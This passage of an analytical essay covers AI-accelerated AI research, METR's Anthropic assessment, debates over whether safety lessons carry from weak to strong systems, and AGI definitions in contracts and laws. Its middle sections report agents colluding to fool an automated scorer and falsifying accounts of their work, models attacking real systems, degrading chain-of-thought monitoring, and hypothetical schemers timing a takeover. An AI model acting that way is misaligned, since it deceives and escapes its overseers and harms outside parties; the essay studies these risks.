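The finished system needs chips too. In one of Burtsev's examples, superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, the supply grows about 28% a year, and the supply is twice what AGI needs when AGI becomes possible. The supply must then grow another fiftyfold, which takes nearly 16 years, while the software would be ready in 12. But the largest training runs have been growing about fourfold a year, and at that rate fiftyfold growth takes less than three years. The supply of computing power is therefore a serious constraint mainly if money or electricity runs short.

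In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Cotra, Arvind Narayanan gives a different reason for expecting slow growth. A system that books travel has to run into real failures before it can learn from them. Collecting those failures takes time, and customers may not want to have it tested on them. Narayanan thinks AI that writes research summaries has been more useful than AI that shops because a wrong purchase costs money.

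Cotra worries that companies might get around the limit by training AI almost entirely on simulations and internal company work, producing a system that learns new jobs as flexibly as a person does. Narayanan agreed that this kind of transfer from games and simulations to messy tasks would be evidence against the speed limit.

AI research is unusually well placed to avoid this limit because the work happens on the company's own computers, many of the results are numbers, and a failed experiment mostly wastes computing time. The limit seems much more plausible for medicine or for running a business. Both sides could then be partly right, if systems improve very quickly at designing AI and much more slowly at jobs where they have to learn from patients or customers. A definition of AGI that includes those jobs would put its arrival fairly late in this process.

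Cotra also described a hypothetical look inside the AI companies that showed AI systems getting broad authority, up to leading teams and moving large sums of money. Narayanan said this would be really strong evidence and would change many of the views they had discussed. METR has since had a partial look inside AI companies.

### What METR found at Anthropic

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026, studying Anthropic's records of benchmark scores, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about fifteen employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

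The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It also reports that other ways of doing the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so the wider range is the better guide.

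The estimate drops to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise and account for part of the doubling, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR dated unreleased models by the day most Anthropic employees could use them. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, these models make it much harder to argue that there was a single jump, at Mythos, and no lasting change of pace. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue that. So people who date the first AGI by its public launch could be looking at a system that its developer has already surpassed.

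A doubling of pace doesn't by itself show that AI caused it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. AI had little to do with the research behind that shift. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the new acceleration, but thinks other factors besides AI probably played a large part in late 2025. It guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. Anthropic's staff disagree about AI's share.

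### What a doubling requires

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster the researchers must have become. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Effective compute grows through more training compute and better algorithms, and only algorithmic progress has sped up. If the two normally contribute equally, algorithmic progress must triple for overall progress to double, because 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1. If algorithms normally contribute two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Since the size and cause of the speed-up are both uncertain, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

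Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labour and experiments. In Cotra's simple model, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. Without more chips for experiments, labour has to become four times as productive to double the rate, and nine times as productive to triple it. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour has to keep becoming more productive to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates, very roughly, that it has to become about ten times as productive. This is like each researcher doing ten days' work in one day, which is better than having ten times as many researchers, because they would have to coordinate.

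Anthropic's staff gave a similar number in informal emoji polls, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. The match means little, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had already found a staff survey a weak guide to risk because of its small sample, the framing of its questions and the known difficulty of getting well-judged answers.

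Cotra's result also depends heavily on the square root. If experiments counted for three-quarters of discovery and labour for a quarter, researchers would have to be 81 times as productive to triple the rate. That is not believable, though a tenfold increase is. So if AI really has caused most of a doubling, a shortage of chips cannot yet be limiting progress as much as the more pessimistic of Whitfill and Wu's two answers suggests.

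Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Burtsev's model gives that reason some support, because sharing shortens the interval in that model. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers would need that analysis to estimate r.

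Delays in public reporting are also a problem. In August, Anthropic's public risk report estimated the speed-up at less than a factor of two. The private version expressed less certainty, Brinsa reports, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic still said only that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, although Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that it already had.

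The assessment also covers a narrow kind of progress, on well-specified tasks that a grader can mark. METR says it is uncertain how far the gains carry over to messier work. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described early signs of such contributions. The calculation with r doesn't apply yet because it assumes that people have left the loop, and at Anthropic they are still in it.

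### Two companies' own figures

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The ratings behind this estimate came from Anthropic's own models, so Claude was in effect assessing its own contribution.

Even if the figure is right, it measures a share of the work, not speed. Suppose the 26% used to take up 26% of everyone's time and now takes none. The company would finish its work only 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. A doubling would have to come largely from AI helping with the work that people still lead. By the same arithmetic, the last part of automation brings the largest speedups. With enough chips, a company that hands over 90% of its work could go ten times as fast, and one that hands over 99% could go a hundred times as fast.

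RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls AI's acceleration of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains. It suggests that planners should rethink their slower scenarios if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. Mowshowitz reports that Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The trend rose from 1% to 26% in six months and could easily continue to that point, but it could also flatten once only the hard parts are left.

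Google DeepMind looked for a speed-up at about the same time and didn't find one. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed that to more computing power and organisational investment.

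AI could be helping even though the rate of progress is steady. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress might have slowed without it. But DeepMind's finding shows that a company can automate most of its coding with no change in its rate of progress, which is a good reason to be wary of arguments based on lines of code. The finding also fits METR's lower estimate for all developers better than its estimate for Anthropic alone.

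In late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The situation may have changed in two months, or he may have meant ordinary help from AI tools, which is consistent with the October finding. He made the remark in an interview and gave no figure, so it shouldn't outweigh the October measurement.

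### A loop that starts before AGI

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, AI overtakes the best human programmers in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Mowshowitz estimates that the speed-up METR found is several months ahead of the scenario. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation, which assumes the acceleration compounds, gives superintelligence within a year.

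Everything depends on that compounding. In the invented example from the start, capability grew 40% a year and the best system was about twice as capable as the first AGI after two years. The same two years look very different if the pace has already doubled by the time AGI arrives:

| Pace after the first AGI | Progress in two years, in years at the old pace | Best system compared with the first AGI |
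|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 2 | 2 times |
| Twice the old pace, steady | 4 | 4 times |
| Twice, and doubling every year | 8.7 | 18 times |
| Twice, and doubling every six months | 21.6 | about 1,450 times |

METR's public evidence supports something like the second row, for one company and one kind of task. It can't distinguish that row from the ones below it, because a year of faster progress is too short to show whether the pace is itself still rising. (The last row should also run into some limit before two years are up.)

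The models behind this acceleration are pre-AGI by most definitions. METR had complained in May that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. In Burtsev's model, the loop can become self-amplifying at any level of capability, so it need not change at the AGI threshold.

A loop that starts early makes the last step before AGI larger, but not by much. In the example, four releases a year meant steps of 8.8%. If progress is twice as fast, each step is about 18%, so the first AGI could score up to 118 instead of 109 against a threshold of 100. If the developer also finishes systems twice as often, the steps go back to 8.8% and the first AGI is as close to the threshold as before, but its successor arrives in six weeks instead of three months.

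AI may become better than any person at AI research while it still fails at something an ordinary adult can do. Under a strict definition, it would not yet count as AGI. Systems that aren't AGI would then build the first AGI, and they might already be training its successor by the time anyone had finished testing it.

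## 2025 and 2026: whether safety lessons from weaker systems carry over

If the first AGI is weaker than its successors, its developers may be able to make their mistakes while the consequences are still survivable. The hopeful argument about safety has four steps. First, early systems are too weak to do damage that people can't repair. Second, people notice when a system misbehaves. Third, they work out why and correct it. Fourth, the correction still works in the next system, which is also capable enough to help make its own successor safe.

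OpenAI relies on this argument to defend "iterative deployment", its policy of releasing systems as they improve and learning from their use. If progress is continuous, the company wrote in 2025, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It doesn't think theory alone can predict how an AI will go wrong, so it wants evidence from real use. It also layers safeguards so that all of them would have to fail at once for harm to occur. If a model were too risky for general release, OpenAI might give access only to trusted users, or keep the model in-house and release only what it produced.

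OpenAI hedges the last step. It calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and it says that using AI to align superintelligence is "not yet proven". (Aligning an AI means getting it to act on the goals and values that people intend.)

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, stated the underlying assumption that future systems will largely be scaled-up versions of current ones. Barak also concluded that if successes carry over, so do failures, and that a safety method that shows no sign of working today probably won't work on a stronger system.

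### The line after which mistakes are final

In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reject the last step. They divide AI development into the time before AI could kill everyone or resist attempts to change its goals, and the time after. They argue that people can test safety methods only in the first period, because a failure in the second would leave nobody to learn from it. The methods therefore have to work the first time they are used on AI that dangerous. Yudkowsky made the same point in *AGI Ruin* (2022), writing that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal".

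*A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, describes someone who wants to make a colleague, Bob, dictator of the country and first tests him as mock dictator of a town. Bob behaves well. But the townspeople can still beat him up and deny him the job, so the trial doesn't show what he would do with an army. Similarly, researchers could try to trick a weak AI into believing it had a real chance to seize power, and then train it not to take the chance. That would produce good behaviour in an easily fooled AI presented with fake weapons.

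Their other comparison is with Newton's mechanics, which made very accurate predictions in many areas but fails near the speed of light. Before Einstein, the only warnings were small anomalies, such as one in Mercury's orbit.

This argument shows that safety methods have to work in a new situation, but not that they will fail there. One participant in a later debate about the book remarked that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Whether a safety method is more like the machine or Newton's theory depends on why it works. If training has left a system with no desire for power, it should behave much the same when power is within reach. If the system behaves well only because misbehaviour wouldn't benefit it, its behaviour may change once misbehaviour would. Nobody can currently tell these cases apart reliably by looking inside a model.

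The line also differs from the AGI threshold because it depends on how well people defend themselves as well as on what AI can do. An AI that is brilliant at mathematics but has no access to anything could be on the safe side of the line. A large group of expert hacking agents might be on the unsafe side even if they can't follow a film.

### MIRI's answer to OpenAI

*A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which MIRI published as its author's personal view, objects that "continuous" doesn't mean slow. It points out that OpenAI expects AGI to start transforming the world within a few years, and argues that being able to predict such a change wouldn't make it manageable.

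This seems right, and it makes a weak first AGI less reassuring. The low-entry claim is about how capable the first system is when it arrives. Learning from that system takes time, and the time available depends on how quickly its successors follow.

The response also argues that OpenAI has the burden of proof backwards. OpenAI's plan needs an AI good enough to solve the alignment problem but not yet able to cause a catastrophe, and nobody knows where those two levels are or how far apart they are, if they differ at all. The response argues that a company that says it may be building something dangerous should have to show that this gap exists before relying on it.

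The response's charge that OpenAI contradicts itself is weaker. OpenAI cites its 2022 finding that AI-written critiques help people spot flaws as an example of a method that improves with capability. A year after that finding, the company said that its current techniques would not scale to superintelligence, because they rely on human supervision. The two statements are compatible, since AI-written critiques are an attempt to strengthen human supervision. But nobody has shown that such help is enough when the system is much smarter than the people supervising it.

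### Many short steps

Barak replied to the book in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). He expects a series of models, each somewhat more capable and more widely used than the last, rather than a single day on which everything changes. In his view, developers can apply what they learn from earlier problems to the next one, which is only a little harder. In his version of the Bob story, there are many generations of Bobs, who start as interns and work up to running a town and then a province. Every generation would have had to hide its intentions perfectly, while still failing at other tasks, for the first sign of trouble to come when Bobs rule the world. Barak doesn't think safety is assured, but he expects that if people fail, they will have had "many shots and missed them all".

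Yudkowsky answered that crossing the line gradually doesn't remove the need to generalize across it. In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, the reviewer Clara Collier made a more modest claim than Barak's. She said that gradual progress means people might be fine, and that the book doesn't properly address that possibility.

The most detailed case for small steps is *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, which describes a process in which no system has to align another that is vastly cleverer than itself. Developers first train AI agents that they can trust with research projects that would take an expert 12 months. They then ask these agents to build a system that people can trust with 24-month projects, and so on. An agent can supervise one better than itself if it has an advantage. For example, it might set forecasting questions about past events whose outcomes it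 knows and the stronger agent doesn't. Many weaker agents can also work together to check one stronger agent.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the book that a human-level AI couldn't solve the alignment problem, and that an AI able to solve it would already be too dangerous to trust. The relay is meant to avoid needing such an AI, but its first AI must still be trustworthy. One critic of the essay pointed out that Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks, where cheating is fairly easy to detect. Checking whether a year of alignment research has made an AI safer or only better at evading checks is much harder.

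Dividing a long step into short ones doesn't automatically reduce the danger, since there are then more chances to fail. Suppose AI has to advance by a fixed amount after the line, where any failure is final, and that doing it in ten steps carries a 4% risk at each. How much smaller steps help depends on how quickly the risk shrinks with the size of the step:

| Steps | All succeed, if half the step means half the risk | All succeed, if half the step means a quarter of the risk |
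|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66% | 66% |
| 20 | 67% | 82% |
| 40 | 67% | 90% |

In the middle column, quadrupling the number of steps has almost no benefit. Small steps help a lot only if halving the size of a step cuts its risk by much more than half, which may well be the case if developers check and repair the system between steps. Before the line, small steps are clearly better because developers can learn from each failure.

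### When small steps still end in an untested change

In the debate under Barak's post, one participant imagined an AI whose estimate of its own chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and which will act only when the estimate reaches 23%. For 22 days it behaves perfectly. If its developers can trick it into overestimating its chances by five points, it acts on day 18, when its attempt still has an 18% chance of succeeding.

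Barak objected that there would be many copies of the AI, from several companies, and that some would slip up. If each of 1,200 copies independently had a 0.1% chance of giving itself away, the chance that at least one did would be about 70% (1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰). But copies of one model are far from independent, because they have the same training and are likely to make the same choices.

A weak first AGI might also have a reason to act early. Suppose it has a 10% chance of taking over now and expects a successor to have a 90% chance. If it cares only about achieving its goals, waiting is better only if the successor is more than about 11% likely to share them (0.1/0.9). An AI that expects stronger successors with different goals should therefore be tempted to try too early, and people would probably survive the attempt and learn from it. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, asked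 Barak about the opposite case, in which every scheming AI is content for a later one to win. Each generation could then leave the takeover to a later one.

Greenblatt also argued that people can study schemers only while AIs are too weak to hide their intentions reliably, but their methods have to keep working up to the much higher level at which an AI could take over. Schemers just short of hiding reliably are already hard to catch, so if a new training method makes the signs of scheming disappear, researchers can't tell whether the AI has stopped scheming or gotten slightly better at hiding it. Barak agreed that scheming is among the hardest things to study, but still expects useful results from current models.

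The same problem affects ordinary testing. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in the same discussion that existing tests catch some kinds of misalignment and miss others. If developers keep correcting what the tests catch, each generation will look better than the last, even if the misalignment that the tests miss is getting worse. So a falling rate of observed misbehaviour is good evidence about the kinds people know how to look for, but weak evidence about other kinds.

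### The period in which AI can help and can't take over

The hopeful argument needs a period of development that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety* (2025), calls the "AI for AI safety sweet spot". In this period, AI is capable enough to greatly improve safety, if people can get it to do the work, but it can't disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. He calls the next period the "spicy zone", in which AI could take over and people depend on it choosing not to.

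Besides helping with alignment research, AI in this period could secure computer systems, watch for rogue AI, forecast risks, and help rival companies or governments agree on limits and check that everyone keeps to them. Different uses may have different sweet spots. For instance, AI might be good enough to help with negotiations well before it can do original alignment research.

The length of the period depends on how fast capability grows and how far apart the useful and dangerous levels are. Suppose AI becomes very useful for safety at one level of capability and dangerous at four times that level. The period lasts two years if capability doubles every year, and one year if it doubles every six months. Precautions that raise the dangerous level to eight times the useful level add another doubling, which extends the period to a year and a half at the faster pace. Developers can also lengthen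 it by slowing development.

Carlsmith doubts that any of this is guaranteed. There may be no such period, because AI may become dangerous before it becomes useful enough. AI companies may pass through it too quickly, or may fail to get good safety work out of their systems because people can't judge the work or the systems sabotage it. The skills needed to make AI more capable may also arrive before those needed to make it safe. If a company can hold back for only a limited time, this period looks like the best time to do so, though Carlsmith says people are right to be sceptical of anyone who races to the brink and promises to stop at the last second.

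In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, the philosopher William MacAskill says he wants to slow the intelligence explosion itself but thinks somewhat faster progress now may be mildly good, because the explosion would then begin with less computing power available and so unfold more slowly. He says he flip-flops on this.

It isn't clear that the period had begun by late 2026. OpenAI's agents were doing a great deal of research work, but Fortune (2026) reports that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took the agents four to eight hours. People also still chose the priorities and judged the results. The agents' help was useful, but much less than the radical improvement Carlsmith has in mind.

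### Two warnings from systems that people could still stop

In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents failed on a scale that few people had expected. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra describes what was new. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Some 700 of them joined the attack. Most were trying to learn how an automated scorer would judge their work so that they could fool it, and some gave up their own chance of success to get information for the group.

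Six months earlier, the typical publicly known case was a single agent tampering with a test. Barak had predicted that failures would grow in size and be visible well before a catastrophe, and the events of July fit his prediction closely. People stopped the agents, and OpenAI and two independent organisations published reports within weeks.

Cotra is more pessimistic. The investigators discovered only on their second-to-last day that about 7% of the records they examined contained falsified accounts of what an agent had done. The agents were trying to deceive the scorer, not the investigators, and Cotra thinks they could easily have been much stealthier if they had been trying to deceive people. Cotra expects that within about six months AI agents will be able to maintain a hidden, lasting foothold inside an AI company, and isn't sure there will be another warning this clear.

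Learning from such a failure also requires investigating it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says a thorough outside investigation would need complete records, staff interviews, the ability to rerun the models in similar situations, and a way to search the training data for the cause.

Anthropic published an assessment of its own incidents in September 2026. In four cases, Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security exercises. The company had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One of the incidents took place in January and, though survivable, went unnoticed until August because Anthropic's first search had missed the relevant records.

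Anthropic's first diagnosis, in July, was also wrong. It said that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that the models were interpreting the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and were reckless about possible harm. When researchers replayed the most serious case, involving Claude Mythos 5, and made it clearer that the target was real, the model kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A developer that had acted on the July diagnosis alone would have repaired the network without changing the models' behavior.

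Anthropic's tests before release had shown no sign of misalignment this severe. The company has since added tests for it. In a simulated copy of one situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Extra alignment training seems to account for some of the improvement. This roughly fits the hopeful argument, since a failure in one system led to better behaviour in the next.

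But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings in the copy were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about concluding what they would do in a real system. This is a small-scale version of the difficulty with Bob. In the real incidents, the models hid nothing and pursued nothing beyond the exercise they were given, so the lessons may not help much with an AI that hides what it is doing or pursues something else.

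### When a safety method wears out

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says one safety method is becoming less effective as models improve. Reasoning models write out their thoughts before they answer, and a person or another AI can read this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI rewards the model for good results and tries not to reward or punish the reasoning, so the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. In July 2025, Pachocki and researchers from many companies called the method a unique but imperfect opportunity in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. That December, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* said that reading the chain of thought could be far more effective than watching only what a model does.

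Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI's ability to rely on this method was "progressively diminishing" by September 2026. He gives three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers do have to supervise. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. They can also solve harder problems without writing anything down. Pachocki hopes to repair the method, partly by combining it with monitoring of a network's internal activity.

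How models work can also change between generations. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture...* (2026) covers reports that GPT-6 Astra does part of its reasoning in a form other than natural language, which saves computing power and makes the model harder to monitor. A design change like this can matter a lot for safety even if it improves capability only slightly, so it can't be predicted from a smooth curve of test scores.

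Anthropic found a related weakness in one of its newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Other monitors would have caught the incident, which supports OpenAI's preference for several layers of protection. But layers work best when they fail for different reasons, and a model's persuasive writing can cause errors in every layer that relies on it.

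Pachocki still expects progress in alignment to come from work on more capable models, as it did with chain-of-thought monitoring. He says Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. But he doesn't believe any laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He wants the pace of scaling to depend on confidence in safety, with outside auditors or governments enforcing the standard. His position is much more restrictive than the case for iterative deployment his company made 18 months earlier.

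### What depends on AGI and what depends on particular abilities

Pachocki notes that an AI doesn't have to match every human ability to be very dangerous, only to surpass enough of them. Most of the safety conclusions in this debate would fail because of one ability or a few, whether or not the system that had them counted as AGI:

| Conclusion | What would undermine it |
|---|---|
| A sealed test environment will contain the system | Skill at breaking into and out of computers |
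| Reading its reasoning will reveal bad intentions | Skill at thinking without writing, or at controlling what it writes |
| Good behaviour in tests predicts good behaviour in use | Skill at telling tests from real use |
| People can repair whatever damage it does | Enough combined ability to overcome human defences |

The abilities in the first three rows were already causing trouble in the pre-AGI systems of 2026. The last row is the line that Yudkowsky and Soares draw, and people can move that line by improving their defences. A company that saved its strongest precautions for the first AGI would apply most of them too late.

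One kind of safety argument does depend on whether a system counts as AGI. Developers can sometimes argue that a system is safe because it lacks a skill it would need to do serious harm, such as keeping to a plan for weeks or deceiving a suspicious person. This argument can apply even to a system that is superhuman in other ways. Under a strict definition, though, an AGI has no gaps in the skills most people have, so its developers can't rely on such a gap and need another reason to believe it is safe.

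## 2018 to 2026: the AGI line in contracts, laws and company rules

Some rules take effect only when a system counts as AGI, or is about to, so somebody has to decide whether it does. OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains one such rule. OpenAI wrote that it feared the last stages of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

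The Charter's promise applies before AGI exists, which makes sense because the race would be over once someone built it. But someone has to judge whether the rival has good values, how careful it is and how likely it is to succeed. The Charter doesn't specify who, so OpenAI would presumably be judging its own competitor.

The condition also applies to each project separately. Suppose four rivals each have an independent one-in-three chance of building AGI within two years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (2/3)⁴, or about 80%, but none of the four meets the condition. The promise is therefore least likely to apply in a crowded race, where it would be most useful.

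OpenAI still cited the clause in 2023 as a reason to trust its incentives. In April 2026 it published a new statement of principles. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, points out that it omits the promise to step aside. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, instead expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. This commits the company to much less, because it includes no probability and no point at which OpenAI would stop competing.

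A promise to stop competing also raises antitrust concerns. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged the industry to slow down and asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety. Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that Altman backed the call, and that OpenAI then revealed it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

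By 20 September four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, alleging an agreement to slow AI down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The suit may well fail, but a company that openly stopped competing with a rival, as OpenAI's Charter promised, would give later plaintiffs much better evidence.

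### What Microsoft stood to lose

The Charter's definition of AGI, systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, also created a potential dispute between OpenAI and Microsoft, its biggest investor. VentureBeat reported in November 2023 that the six members of OpenAI's non-profit board would decide when the company had attained AGI. Microsoft's licence covered only pre-AGI technology, so it would have had no right to OpenAI's best product once the board decided that product was AGI.

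Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that giving a board this job was unusual but that he saw no legal obstacle. He also foresaw a possible "big dispute", since Microsoft's interest in profit could conflict with the non-profit's mission. Such a dispute would have been hard to settle because the definition doesn't specify which humans a system must outperform, how much work counts as "most", or whether the system has to be doing the work already. A board could have defended a wide range of dates for AGI's arrival, and OpenAI had a financial reason to prefer an early one.

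The companies apparently tried to fix this with the $100 billion profit test. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, citing The Information, reports that the test was added to a definition based on commercially valuable work. At the time, OpenAI didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. If it made $10 billion that year and doubled its profit every year after, its total profit would reach $70 billion at the end of 2031 and pass $100 billion during 2032. Whatever OpenAI was selling in 2032 could then count as AGI under the contract, even if a much more capable model that it kept for research did not.

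According to reports that Willison quotes, the documents refer to systems with the "ability" to generate the profits. Under that wording, OpenAI could have declared AGI before earning them, and the two companies would have been arguing about a sales forecast rather than profits an accountant could count.

Under the October 2025 agreement, which included an expert panel, AGI would no longer end Microsoft's access to new models. Several other terms still depended on AGI, as the table shows. The right-hand column gives the current terms, which Microsoft and OpenAI announced on 27 April 2026.

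| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Through 2032, including post-AGI models | Through 2032 |
| Exclusive rights | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Until verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not covered in the announcement |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |

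"Research methods" meant the confidential techniques OpenAI uses to develop its systems. Microsoft's rights to the trained models didn't end when its rights to these methods did. The 2025 agreement also let Microsoft build AGI on its own. But OpenAI said that if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, limits on computing power would apply to Microsoft's models. The companies therefore used a measurable quantity for the one restriction that Microsoft's engineers would have to observe every day.

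Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that it was unclear how the panel would work or what definition it would use. A panel of experts can make a biased decision less likely, but it can't verify a claim of AGI without a definition. In February 2026 the companies said jointly that the definition and the process were unchanged, and two months later they replaced the deal.

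The new terms use calendar dates, which are hard to dispute. When OpenAI's president declared an "AGI era" that September, neither company's obligations changed.

OpenAI originally excluded AGI from Microsoft's licence to leave it "for the Nonprofit and the rest of humanity". The companies gave up that purpose to make the contract workable, and Microsoft now has a licence to whatever OpenAI builds through 2032, however powerful it is.

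### Who writes the line, and who can move it

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* proposes a two-part procedure for deciding whether a definition of AGI is fit to settle such disputes. One part scores the definition on five criteria. The other is an audit of who wrote it, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies the result, who checks it from outside and who may revise it.

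The paper tests this on the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Definitions based on task performance support the claim, but scales of capability, psychological test batteries and measures of how efficiently a system learns new skills don't. Economic definitions give no answer without evidence that AI is replacing labour, and a sixth position doesn't allow a yes-or-no answer.

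These verdicts use evidence from 2024 and 2025, so they don't apply to the systems of late 2026. One researcher also chose the definitions, scored them and ran the test, and the paper calls for others to repeat the work. The audit is more useful than the scores. Applied to the October 2025 agreement, it shows that two companies with money at stake wrote the line and that one of them would announce the result. A panel would then check that result against a definition outsiders couldn't read. The same two companies could also rewrite everything, and they did so within six months.

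Two companies may do that with their own contract. A government that copies a company's definition into law creates a bigger problem, because it may then be unable to challenge or revise the definition when the company's interests change. The paper calls the ability to challenge or revise a definition "definitional sovereignty".

### Laws that count operations and revenue

Legislators have mostly avoided the problem by leaving AGI out of their laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most heavily to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also uses the $500 million figure (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose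 model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and regulators can designate other models.

The laws also specify the harm they are meant to prevent. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving dangers such as weapons of mass destruction or loss of control. A model can pose that risk even if it lacks other abilities, such as following the plot of a film.

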